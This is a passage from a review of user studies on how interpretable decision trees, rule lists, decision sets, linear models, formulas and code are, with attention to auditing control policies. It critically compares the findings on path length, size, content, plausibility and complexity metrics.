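This doesn't contradict the timed results, which measure how much work a tree takes to use. The ratings measure how complicated the whole tree looks, so they can't show whether questions about deeper leaves take more work.

Several of the differences in the table also disappear for ordinary decision-tree policies, where every test has two outcomes. In that case c2 is exactly twice c1, so the two always rank trees in the same order. Leaf count and node count also rank trees in the same order as each other. The gaps of 0.16 and 0.09 between the correlations in these pairs therefore come from the trees with tests that have more than two outcomes. None of the 11 trees had an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend", and Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending the results to much larger trees.

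### Tables and rule lists

A tree's decisions can also be written as a table or a list of rules. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, propositional rules (which combine tests on single variables) and oblique rules. Business students with no previous experience of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model, and decided whether two models were equivalent. The first two tasks resemble Piltaver's classify and validate tasks, and the third requires reading both models as a whole.

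According to Piltaver and colleagues, the study's results favoured single-hit decision tables, in which every case matches exactly one entry. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) also reports that people were more accurate with tables than with the other formats in a credit-scoring task. Piltaver and colleagues cite the study as consistent with their own finding that people find a 4-leaf tree more comprehensible than a 10-leaf one. The study therefore supports preferring smaller models, but it also shows that format matters, which a node count doesn't measure.

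Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, found a case where people did better with the larger model. They showed 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning two simplified versions of a model that predicts diabetes risk: a tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter rule list. Five questions tested whether participants could find the prediction for a patient or identify the group of patients for whom a factor such as smoking mattered. Participants were significantly more accurate overall with the tree (p = 0.02).

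A rule list is an if/else-if chain, so each rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed. A printed rule shows only its own conditions, and the reader has to supply the negations of the rules above it, whereas a tree shows which tests lead to each result. One question required participants to recognize that only the first three lines of the rule list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. Of the participants, 65% answered it correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree.

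The experiment shows that readers can make more mistakes with a shorter model, in this case the rule list, even when they know how to program. It doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the tree and the list were different models and the answer options had to be adapted to each.

### New names in decision sets

People may not need the tree to classify Piltaver's familiar animals. Someone who reads that an animal has hair and gives milk can answer "mammal" from prior knowledge. Lage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing aliens. Participants chose meals or medicines for an alien using a decision set, a group of rules in which each line gives a condition and an output.

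Each of the six experiments had 150 participants recruited online, 900 in total, but the analysis includes only 367 of them. Most of the others failed the practice questions, so the results come from people who could already use decision sets reasonably well.

There were three kinds of question. Participants chose something the alien would accept (simulation), checked a recommendation (verification), or decided whether a change to one input would change whether the recommendation was right (counterfactual). All three are about a single case. The experiments varied four properties of the decision set:

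- the number of lines (2, 5 or 10)
- the number of terms in each output (2 or 5)
- the number of times the input conditions appeared (2 to 5)
- the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5), and whether each had a name of its own.

In this experiment, a new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. The driving policy could have one too:

```
Named:        tight = near and fast
              tight or wet            -> brake

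Spelled out:  (near and fast) or wet  -> brake
```

The table shows how each change affected the time people took to answer correctly, according to a regression:

| Change | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term per output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more appearance of the input conditions | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

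New concepts and naming them each had a statistically significant effect for both meals and medicines, while the effect of repeated conditions was not significant for either. The paper is inconsistent about the effects of lines and output terms. According to the text, they were significant only for meals, but the p-values in the table meet the stated threshold only for medicines.

Going from 2 lines to 10 added about 8 to 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds. An earlier report, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), likewise found that extra lines and new concepts slowed people down much more than repeated variables did.

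However, the effects of adding a line and adding a concept aren't quite comparable. Participants could skim past lines that didn't apply to their alien, but Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that every new concept was needed for the answer. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how much people had to read closely, rather than any special difficulty with concepts.

People were faster when the concepts were spelled out than when they were named, although Lage and colleagues had expected names to help. The researchers suggest that the named version may be harder to scan, since the reader has to find both the definition and the line that uses it. This matters for programmatic policies, where a named subroutine such as `moveToWall`, used twice, takes as many nodes as writing the code out each time. The named concepts in this experiment also appeared twice, and they made readers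 8 to 13 seconds slower. Names might still save time for readers who already know them, but the experiment didn't test that.

Repeated conditions slowed readers only a little in decision sets with a fixed number of lines, which gives some support to counting distinct predicates instead of nodes. Extra lines still took time to read, so this result doesn't show that a large model is easy to read if it has few distinct predicates.

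None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first, so participants probably spent longer on harder decision sets instead of making more mistakes. The type of question had a larger effect than most of the changes in length. In the experiments on length, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, which is more than the time added by going from 2 lines to 10.

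### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Some readers want to know when a model is wrong, but they may not notice even if they can predict its output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

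The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others saw a model with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and either saw its weights ("clear") or didn't ("black box"). Everyone saw the same apartments and all eight feature values, and all versions of the model predicted the same prices. Any difference between the groups with a model was therefore due to how the researchers presented it.

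For each of twelve apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. A participant who noticed this could give a lower estimate.

As expected, people predicted the model's output best when they could see its weights and it had only two features. But this didn't make them follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their estimates. On the unusual apartments, people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who didn't. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole United States.

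The later experiments suggest that people with a clear model had too much to look at and missed the unusual number of bathrooms. When participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model, those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. When a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the difference between clear and black-box models almost disappeared.

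In an analysis that was not planned in advance, people who could see the weights of the eight-feature model were the worst at predicting its output, worse even than people who couldn't see the weights. Showing people every part of a model may therefore help only if there are few enough parts for them to use.

The experiment used linear models with two or eight features, so it didn't test trees or node counts. It still matters for policy evaluations because they often measure only simulatability, or how well people can predict what a policy will do. An engineer checking a braking policy needs to notice a bad action in an unusual state, and predicting its ordinary actions accurately wouldn't show that they can.

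### Trees that test general concepts

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, compared trees of similar complexity that tested different things. TREPAN is an older algorithm that builds a tree to imitate a neural network. Like many such algorithms, it chooses each test by its information gain, which measures how well the test separates the classes. Confalonieri and colleagues added an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a field and how they are related, and changed the gain to

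```
adjusted gain = (1 − IC) × gain
```

Information content (IC) is close to 0 for a general concept and close to 1 for a specific one. In the loan example, "loan applicant" has an IC of 0.73, so a test on it would keep only 27% of its gain. The algorithm is therefore more likely to choose tests on general concepts, which the researchers expected people to understand more easily. A test on anything missing from the ontology has an adjusted gain of zero.

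The study had 63 participants, all friends or acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 had a PhD. Each participant saw six trees about either loans or heart disease. The trees came in three sizes, with up to 10, 11 to 20, or 21 to 30 tests, and each size had one version built with the ontology and one without. Participants classified cases, which required tracing one path. They also judged statements, such as whether education affects a man's eligibility for a loan, which required looking at several branches.

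| Task | Measure | Without ontology | With ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Correct | 87% | 94% |
| Classification | Mean time | 43.3 s | 24.3 s |
| Inspecting statements | Correct | 78% | 90% |
| Inspecting statements | Mean time | 35.9 s | 26.6 s |

Confalonieri and colleagues measured the trees' complexity with a formula, based on Piltaver's results, that combines leaf count with the branching along all the paths. By that measure, using the ontology made the trees only slightly simpler, with scores falling from 3.56 to 3.46 for heart disease and from 2.89 to 2.63 for loans. Yet people classified cases 44% faster on average with the trees built using the ontology.

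The average overstates the benefit for a typical question. Without the ontology, classification times had a mean of 43 seconds and a standard deviation of 61, so some very slow answers must have raised the mean. The difference was also significant in an analysis of log times, which reduces the influence of such answers.

More complex trees still led to slower and less accurate answers. The evidence that complexity affected accuracy was about as strong as the evidence that the ontology did (z = −3.47 and 3.70, respectively). Complexity affected participants' confidence most when they inspected statements, which fits Piltaver's finding that leaf count matters more when people need a larger part of the tree.

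The experiment shows that content can matter when size barely changes, but it doesn't prove that general concepts were the reason. The two versions tested different variables, and perhaps some of those were easier to look up or came in a more natural order. An experiment that kept the tree the same and changed only the concepts its tests refer to could settle this. The trees built with the ontology also copied the neural networks slightly less faithfully, by 0.1 percentage points for loans and 1.1 for heart disease.

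### Rules used from memory

In most of these experiments, participants could look at the model while they answered. An operator may have to remember a policy instead, and a small experiment suggests that the best size is different when people work from memory. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers*, showed 16 university students patterns, such as "male students", that summarize which groups of viewers gave films high ratings. For each new group, participants judged whether its ratings were among the highest, above average or below average. Half used 5 patterns and half used 10.

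| | 5 patterns | 10 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Picked out the top groups, patterns in view | 77% | 83% |
| Picked out the top groups, from memory | 77% | 67% |

Participants did somewhat better with ten patterns than with five when they could see the patterns, but worse when they worked from memory. The scores depend on the actual ratings, so they reflect how informative the patterns were as well as how well people understood them. More patterns carried more information, but participants had trouble remembering it. With only eight people in each group, the exact differences are unreliable.

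Wen and colleagues also compared their patterns with a decision tree, using different settings. When people could see the rules, 79% of answers based on the tree correctly distinguished the top groups from the rest, but this fell to 63% when they answered from memory. For the patterns, it fell only from 85% to 79%. Unlike the patterns, the tree had conditions with inequalities and negations.

Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, approached the same trade-off without choosing a size limit in advance. More rules give learners more knowledge but can overload them. The researchers used trees to teach people to recognize cases of suspected cancer that need further tests. Comprehension correlated with characteristics of the trees, so they trained a machine-learning model to predict comprehension from a tree and used it to choose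 which tree to teach. They report significantly better understanding and classification in further experiments with Crohn's disease data.

Experiments with people determine how much the characteristics of a tree matter, and a node count lacks this kind of evidence. But the model was trained on how well people learn to make medical decisions themselves. Anyone who wants to predict how well people understand a robot's policy would need new experiments with tasks and readers like their own.

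### Path length, size and content compared

Path length is the best-supported measure of how hard it is to trace one decision. Piltaver and colleagues found that it had a consistent effect even in small trees, and the operation counts of Slack and colleagues support this too. Total size matters more when people have to search or inspect the tree. Content can matter at least as much as modest differences in size. In Lage's decision sets, one new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines.

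These results don't show how to weigh tests, leaves and concepts against one another. The studies used different models and ranges of size, and only Confalonieri and colleagues varied both size and content within one experiment. Any formula would also have to depend on the reader's task, since question depth matters most for understanding one decision and may be of little use to an auditor.

Average leaf depth has indirect support as a proxy for interpretability, because it summarizes the paths people would have to follow. Support for maximum depth is much weaker. In Piltaver's survey, overall depth made almost no difference to how people rated two trees with the same number of leaves. Work on algorithms sometimes treats the evidence as more settled than this. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, for example, states that recent empirical studies confirm that interpretability depends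 critically on a tree's size and on the average or maximum depth of its leaves.

### From classification to control

The results on path length apply most directly to tracing one recorded action of a policy, but even this task differs from the experiments. Piltaver and colleagues used animals with mostly yes-or-no attributes, whereas many policies compare numbers with thresholds. The researchers themselves call for tests in domains with many numerical variables. Their largest tree had 11 leaves, while the VIPER tree for Atari Pong has 385 leaves (769 nodes). Individual paths in the Pong tree may still be easy to follow, but none of these experiments shows whether anyone could audit the whole tree.

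Following a policy over time is harder, because the time and errors from each decision add up. The average classification question in Piltaver's survey took 17.8 seconds. At that rate, tracing all 500 decisions of a full CartPole episode would take about two and a half hours. Respondents answered 97.6% of these questions correctly, but if mistakes were independent, the chance of tracing 20 decisions without one would be about 62%, and for 100 decisions about 9%. Practice could improve these figures, and a reader who notices that the same action will be repeated doesn't have to trace every decision.

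In a classification survey, a wrong answer doesn't affect the next question. But someone predicting what a vehicle will do has to use each predicted action to work out the next state, so one mistake can make every later prediction wrong, even if they read the rest of the tree correctly.

Bastani and colleagues also showed the same 46 graduate students a 15-node tree and a smaller decision set, both of which imitated a cart-pole control policy. The students had to give the action for one state and answer two questions about symmetries of the whole policy, such as whether the action depends on the cart's position, which in theory it shouldn't. Most answered each question correctly, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the tree and the decision set.

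The tree shows that the action depends on the cart's position. Bastani and colleagues think this is because the simulation always starts from similar positions, and they warn that the policy may not work as well from others. A small model helped readers find a flaw that a high score in the simulation would have hidden. But the researchers never asked those readers whether the pole would stay up from a new starting position. The answer also depends on the physics of the cart and pole.

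## Which models people say they prefer or believe

Researchers can ask people which of two models they find clearer or more believable, instead of timing them or counting their mistakes. The two approaches can give different results, as they did in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues.

### Preferences that changed with the subject

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare pairs of classification models, according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018). Six learning algorithms produced the models, some as trees and others as sets of rules. The study used one dataset about employment contracts, called Labor, and another about prescribing contact lenses.

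The students found larger models more understandable for Labor but preferred smaller ones for contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson attributed the difference to prior knowledge. They expected students to know something about employment, so the extra steps and attributes in a larger model may have helped the students follow its decisions. Few students would have known how an optician chooses a lens, which would make a complex model harder to understand.

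This explanation is reasonable, but two datasets can't establish it, because they differ in more than familiarity and the researchers estimated the students' knowledge instead of varying it. A better test would be to show the same models to people who know the subject and people who don't. Still, the Labor result shows that people don't always prefer the smaller model.

### Longer rules and plausibility

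Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people which of two rules was more plausible, meaning that it seemed reasonable or likely to be true. Their five experiments collected 2,958 judgements from 390 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, whom they recruited through the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower. One pair of rules was about mushrooms:

```
Rule 1: if the gill size is broad
        and the stalk surface above the ring is smooth
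        and the mushroom has one ring
        and the spore print is brown          -> edible

Rule 2: if the odour is anise                 -> edible
```

Participants answered on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one rule to strongly preferring the other. The rules in a pair covered similar numbers of cases and were usually about equally accurate, though participants didn't see those figures in the first experiment. The researchers chose topics that most people could understand without knowing whether a given rule was true, so participants had to rely on common sense.

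| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgements | Kendall's τ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | < 0.001 |

Kendall's τ is a correlation coefficient that ranges from −1 to 1. Here, a positive value means that people favoured the longer rule more strongly when the difference in length was greater. The calculation compares judgements two at a time, checking whether the one with the larger difference in length also shows the stronger preference for the longer rule. Without ties, a τ of 0.20 means that this is true in 60% of the comparisons and false in 40%.

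People preferred longer rules for two subjects and had no clear preference for the other two. But the strongest result depends on only ten pairs of mushroom rules, with 25 judgements for each. The analysis treats every judgement as a separate data point, although judgements about the same pair are not independent. If a few of the longer rules mentioned something people associate with safe mushrooms, that could account for much of the correlation. The p-values therefore probably overstate the evidence that the result would hold for new rules.

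Part of the preference seems to come from misreading "and". In "she invited friends and colleagues", the word adds one group to another, but in a rule it selects only the cases that meet both conditions. Someone who reads a rule the first way will think every extra condition makes it apply to more cases. In the second experiment, participants also answered test questions in which one rule had conditions that could never be true together.

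After this check, τ fell from 0.20 to −0.03 for cities, and from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushrooms, where it remained significant. But the share of people who failed the initial quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The questions may have removed careless participants as well as those who misread "and", so it isn't clear how much of the drop in τ is due to that misreading.

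The same misreading could be serious with a policy. Changing "brake if the gap is under 10 metres" to "brake if the gap is under 10 metres and the road is wet" makes the vehicle brake in fewer states, but a reader who misreads "and" would expect it to brake in more.

### Why extra conditions can be convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for length to the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated with a description of a fictional woman, Linda. She is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. In their 1983 study, 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding "feminist" makes the option fit Linda's description better, and people seem to judge probability by that fit.

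The comparison with rules is imperfect because adding a condition makes a rule cover fewer cases but may make it more reliable in those cases. For example, "if it smells foul and has a scaly stalk, it is poisonous" could be right more often than "if it has a scaly stalk, it is poisonous". So preferring the longer rule isn't necessarily a mistake in logic. In these experiments, the extra conditions usually made little difference to accuracy, but the participants could not have known that.

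Another possibility is that people accept a rule because of its most convincing condition. In the fourth experiment, other participants rated the relevance of individual attributes or conditions. For cities, the relevance of a rule's best condition correlated with plausibility at 0.31. For mushrooms, the correlation was 0.27 for the most relevant attribute and −0.11 for the average relevance of the attributes. A long rule can therefore gain credibility from one good condition even if the others are weak. But adding a condition never lowers the maximum relevance, so the maximum tends to rise with length, and these correlations don't separate the effect of the best condition from the effect of length.

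Familiar names might also make a rule more credible. People guessing which of two cities is larger tend to choose the one they have heard of, and a longer rule has more chances to include something familiar. The fifth experiment used PageRank, a score based here on the links between Wikipedia articles, to estimate familiarity. None of the correlations with plausibility was statistically significant. Familiarity may matter little, or PageRank may be a poor measure of what people recognize.

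People may also favor longer rules when they can see accuracy figures. In the third experiment, participants learned how many films matched each rule and how often the rule was right. One rule predicted that English-language films would have bad ratings, and was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. A longer rule, which covered only English-language films released in 2010, was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. With so few films, the second percentage has a standard error of almost 7 points, so the difference is too small to show that the longer rule is more accurate.

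Yet once participants saw the figures, plausibility correlated with the percentage correct (0.24), while the number of matching films had no significant effect. Longer rules tend to match fewer cases and fit them more closely, so people who look only at the percentage will tend to favour longer rules.

Extra conditions can also make a rule less believable. In earlier work, Paulheim found that people trusted rules more when the conditions belonged together. They accepted that a city has a high quality of living if it is a European capital of culture and home to many book publishers, but were less convinced if the second condition was about airlines. Evidence that only weakly supports a conclusion can even reduce belief in it, as Martire and colleagues found in 2013 with forensic evidence of a suspect's guilt.

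Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, discuss twenty biases and related effects that could distort how people read rules, and suggest ways to counter many of them. They found no studies of these effects that focused on machine learning, so most of their suggestions come from experiments on other kinds of judgement. Two of the three researchers also worked on the rule experiments above, which seem to have been among the first direct tests.

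### Doctors who wanted more detail

Experts may reject a short model because it leaves out things they consider important. *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine* (Lavrac, 1999) describes an earlier study in which a specialist evaluated decision trees for the early diagnosis of rheumatic diseases. The specialist found many of the trees "unnatural" and said they should give more information, although the trees were significantly more accurate than medical experts.

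The trees were short because the learning program had pruned them to avoid fitting noise in the data. The researchers explained this and encouraged the specialist to put some of the pruned branches back. The specialist preferred the resulting larger trees even though they were less accurate. This case involves only one person.

Lavrac and her collaborators had a similar experience with learned rules for the same diseases. They then added combinations of symptoms that a specialist considered meaningful, such as a type of joint pain together with how long morning stiffness lasted, but the specialist was only slightly more satisfied.

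Lavrac also mentions a problem unrelated to size. A small change in the data often produces a very different tree, which makes doctors trust both the diagnosis and its explanation less.

Doctors were happier with naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence from every available feature. Each feature contributes

```
log2 P(diagnosis given the feature) − log2 P(diagnosis)
```

A symptom that raises the probability of a diagnosis from 10% to 40% counts as 2 bits in favour of that diagnosis. Doctors told the researchers that adding up the evidence for and against a diagnosis was close to how they worked. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts likewise rejected tree-based rules as too short and preferred naive Bayes. That study appears to belong to the line of work Lavrac describes, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent evidence.

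A long rule can also have a different purpose from a short one. "It has a trunk" is enough to distinguish an elephant from other animals, but it doesn't describe the elephant's size, skin, ears or tusks. Fürnkranz and colleagues call the short version a discriminative rule and the full description a characteristic one. An expert who complains that a tree "didn't tell enough" may want characteristic rules from an algorithm that optimized for discriminative ones.

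They print two lists of rules for poisonous mushrooms that illustrate the difference:

| | Short rules | Long rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the list | 11 | 7 |
| Conditions in all rules | 13 | 35 |
| Poisonous mushrooms identified | 3,916 | 3,916 |
| Edible mushrooms wrongly included | 0 | 0 |

The list of long rules has fewer rules but almost three times as many conditions. Fürnkranz and colleagues think the long rules look more convincing because most of the short rules rely on a single feature. But three of those short rules use smell, which anyone can check immediately, while the long rules use veils, rings and stalks and leave out smell. A person holding a mushroom may well do better with the short rules.

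### What the cited works contain

Lavrac's article surveys data-mining techniques and reports no new user study. Its section on interpretability consists of the second-hand report about the specialist, a summary of Lavrac's earlier work, and general statements about what doctors like. Lavrac describes decision trees as fairly easy to understand and usable without a computer, but gives no measurements to support this. The article's comments on size mostly favour larger trees, so a paper that cited it as experimental support for smaller ones would get the direction of the preference wrong.

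The other frequently cited source is *Comprehensible classification models* by Freitas, which its subtitle calls a position paper. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, it reviews other people's work, compares types of classifier and points out several drawbacks of using size as the only measure of interpretability. The pruning paper draws partly on it to claim that user studies favour trees and to warn about relying on size. A position paper of this kind can support the warning much better than the claim about user studies.

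Piltaver and Huysmans provide better evidence because they measured how people performed, but later summaries can omit important details. For example, Fürnkranz and colleagues say Piltaver found "a clear relationship between model complexity and interpretability", but they don't separate the strong effect of question depth from the weaker effect of leaf count. Piltaver and colleagues had cited user studies as evidence that measures based only on complexity are too simple. Fürnkranz and colleagues also note that Huysmans doesn't report how much the participants knew about the subject, the factor Allahyari and Lavesson thought could reverse the preference.

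### Plausibility and understanding

One objection to the evidence for longer models is that finding a model plausible is different from understanding it. Fürnkranz and colleagues accept this and define three separate properties. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, more justifiable if it conflicts less with what the user already knows, and more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it.

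They give the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which anyone can apply without error but nobody should believe. A person may also accept a rule that they have misread. None of the five experiments asked participants to apply a rule, so the results can't show whether the longer rules were harder or easier to use.

People who operate or audit a policy mainly need to understand it. Believing in it doesn't help them predict its actions or find dangerous ones, and could make an auditor less careful. They also need to know the task well enough to recognize a bad action, so justifiability is more useful to them than plausibility.

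Plausibility matters for adoption, since an accurate tree doesn't help a doctor who refuses to use it. An expert's objections can also reveal a fault, such as a symptom missing from the data. But the rheumatology trees became less accurate when the specialist made them more acceptable, so designers should test such changes before keeping them.

One way to avoid that loss is to show extra information next to the model instead of changing it. Gamberger and Lavrač (2003) did this with "supporting factors", attributes that a rule doesn't use but that differ strongly between the groups it separates. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these factors. A decision tree for driving could similarly include a note next to "brake hard" that the car in front usually has its brake lights on in those states. The tree would stay the same size and choose the same actions, but some readers might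 wrongly conclude that the vehicle responds to brake lights.

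## Experiments with formulas and program code

Someone following a decision tree mostly makes comparisons. A program can also contain arithmetic, loops and named routines, and the experiments with trees provide little evidence about how hard those are to read. Evidence on these features comes from work on mathematical formulas, ordinary source code and logic programs.

### A complexity formula fitted to a survey

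A policy can be a formula, for example one that calculates braking force from the gap and the speed. Genetic programming often keeps formulas short by minimizing their node count, which counts a sine the same as a plus sign. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) asked people questions about formulas and used the answers to estimate how much each kind of part affects interpretability.

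They generated 1,000 random formulas from four variables, some constants and eight operations: the four arithmetic ones, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions with four options each. Half tested simulatability. One of these asked for the value closest to the output of

```
(5 × x1 + 1) / cos(x2 − 3.14)      with x1 = 8 and x2 = 6.28
```

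The answer is −41, because the numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1. The other questions asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether its value stays within limits. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

The survey went out by email, Reddit and Twitter, and collected 2,672 answers from 334 responses. Virgolin and colleagues described each formula by four counts and pooled the answers for formulas with the same counts. After dropping groups with fewer than ten answers, they had 73 data points. For each one they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and fitted a linear model to the result, expressed as a percentage:

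```
score = 79.1 − 0.2 × ℓ − 0.5 × n_o − 3.4 × n_nao − 4.5 × n_naoc
```

Here ℓ is the number of nodes, n_o the number of operations, and n_nao the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sines. The last term, n_naoc, counts non-arithmetic operations applied directly to one another. In the example below, sin(cos(x)) counts as one. A higher score means an easier formula.

| | 2 × gap − 3 × speed | sin(cos(gap × speed)) + 2 |
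|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 7 | 7 |
| Operations | 3 | 4 |
| Non-arithmetic operations | 0 | 2 |
| Directly nested non-arithmetic operations | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 76.2 | 64.4 |

The two expressions have the same number of nodes, but their scores differ by 11.8 points. Adding a variable to an expression, as in "+ wind", adds two nodes and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.9. After 13 such additions, the first expression would have 33 nodes and about the same score as the second. People would very likely find a 33-node sum harder than the short expression with the sine. The survey didn't test this, because its formulas were at most four levels deep and so had at most 31 nodes.

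In cross-validation, the model explained about half of the variation between the 73 data points. Each data point averages at least ten answers, so individual answers vary more than the data points do. The separate coefficients for ℓ and n_o are somewhat uncertain. Longer formulas have more operations, so the model could have divided the weight between the two differently without fitting much worse. The large weights on non-arithmetic operations are more credible.

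The score also combines two tasks, calculating a formula's output and describing its behaviour. Virgolin and colleagues assumed these were equally good tests of interpretability, but a formula can be easy to calculate and hard to describe. The study had too few respondents to fit separate models for experts and beginners.

Earlier researchers had chosen such weights by hand. *BASIL* describes, for example, how Hein and colleagues used genetic programming to find algebraic policies from recorded trajectories. Virgolin and colleagues say this work measured complexity with ad hoc weights for variables, constants and operations. Weights fitted to a survey, even a small one, are an improvement.

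Virgolin and colleagues then used their model inside genetic programming on 13 regression datasets. One version of the algorithm minimized prediction error and node count, while the other minimized error and the complexity estimated by their model. The most accurate formulas found with the model had significantly lower training error than the most accurate ones found with node count on 12 of the 13 datasets, though fewer of the differences persisted on new data. The formulas found with the model were often longer but typically had fewer non-arithmetic operations.

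The researchers think the lower error came from greater variety in the population, because a measure with four inputs lets more kinds of formula survive. This variety helps the search, but it is not evidence of how well readers understand the formulas. The researchers judged the resulting formulas "arguably more interpretable" by looking at them, and did not test them with new participants.

### Scoring a tree with the same formula

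The fitted formula needs only four counts, so it would be easy to apply to other kinds of policy, such as trees produced by evolutionary search. Custode and Iacca evolve the structure of a tree and use Q-learning to choose the action at each leaf. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management* (Genetti, 2025) uses a two-level scheme of this kind, in which an outer loop evolves the tests and an inner loop learns each leaf's action from rewards.

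But the survey contained no trees, and none of its eight operations was a comparison or an "if", so anyone who scores a tree this way has to decide whether to count those as arithmetic. The chain-shaped driving policy from earlier has three tests and four actions. Written as one expression, each test takes four nodes (an "if", a comparison, a variable and a constant), which makes 16 nodes and 6 operations. The policy scores 72.9 if comparisons and "if" both count as arithmetic. Counting "if" as non-arithmetic lowers the score to 53.7, because the policy then has three non-arithmetic operations, two of which sit directly inside another.

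The survey gives no reason to prefer either score. It also doesn't show whether the chain is easier than the balanced tree, which gets the same score as the chain under both conventions. Virgolin and colleagues suggest trying their approach on decision trees, which would require asking people about trees and fitting new coefficients.

### Four measures of source code

Software engineers measure complexity to find code that will be hard to maintain. The two fragments below make a vehicle do the same thing.

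```
Nested                        Combined

while driving:                while driving:
    if gap < 20:                  if gap < 20 and speed > 5:
        if speed > 5:                 brake
            brake                 move
    move
```

Lines of code is the simplest measure. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, estimates the number of independent paths through the code. For fragments like these, it equals the number of decisions plus one, with each "and" counted as an extra decision.

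Halstead's measures are computed from a program's operators and operands. If N is the total number of both and η is the number of different ones, the volume is N × log2 η. If `brake` and `move` count as operators, the nested fragment has 12 symbols, 11 of them different, so its volume is 12 × log2 11 ≈ 41.5. These 12 symbols are also the nodes of its AST, excluding sequencing nodes, so volume is roughly the node count times the number of bits needed to identify one symbol. A program that reuses a few symbols therefore has a lower volume than one of the same length with more different symbols. Halstead's difficulty is half the number of different operators times the average number of times each operand is used.

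The company SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. It adds 1 for each break in the linear flow, such as a loop, a condition or a sequence of logical operators, and another 1 for every level of nesting around a loop or condition. In the nested fragment, the loop adds 1, the first "if" adds 2 and the second "if" adds 3. In the combined fragment, the loop adds 1, the "if" adds 2 and the "and" adds 1.

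| Measure | Nested | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 5 | 4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 4 |
| Halstead volume | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| Halstead difficulty | 3 | 3.5 |
| Cognitive complexity | 6 | 4 |

The combined version scores better on lines of code and cognitive complexity, the nested one scores slightly better on Halstead's measures, and both have the same cyclomatic complexity. These measures therefore can't all match which version readers find harder. Like Piltaver's measures for trees, they don't depend on whether the variable names mean anything to the reader.

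### A test of 121 metrics

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, tested 121 metrics, including lines of code, cyclomatic complexity and Halstead volume. Of these, 105 described the code, 11 described its documentation and 5 described the developer, for example by years of programming experience.

Sixty-three developers and students each read up to eight Java methods from a set of 50, drawn from ten real systems. They could look up other code and search the web, as they would at work. When they clicked a button to say they had understood a method, it disappeared and they were asked three questions, about what a name meant, what a call to another method did, and why the code used a particular external component. The 444 evaluations gave six measures of understanding, based on what participants claimed, how many questions they answered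 correctly and how long they took. One measure identified people who wrongly believed they had understood.

None of the 121 metrics captured understanding by any of these measures. Only one correlated with time, at 0.11, and eight correlated with participants' judgements, none more strongly than −0.13. Models that combined several metrics did better, but not well enough for practical use. Trockman and colleagues reanalysed an earlier version of the data and also found that combined code features had a small but significant relationship with understanding.

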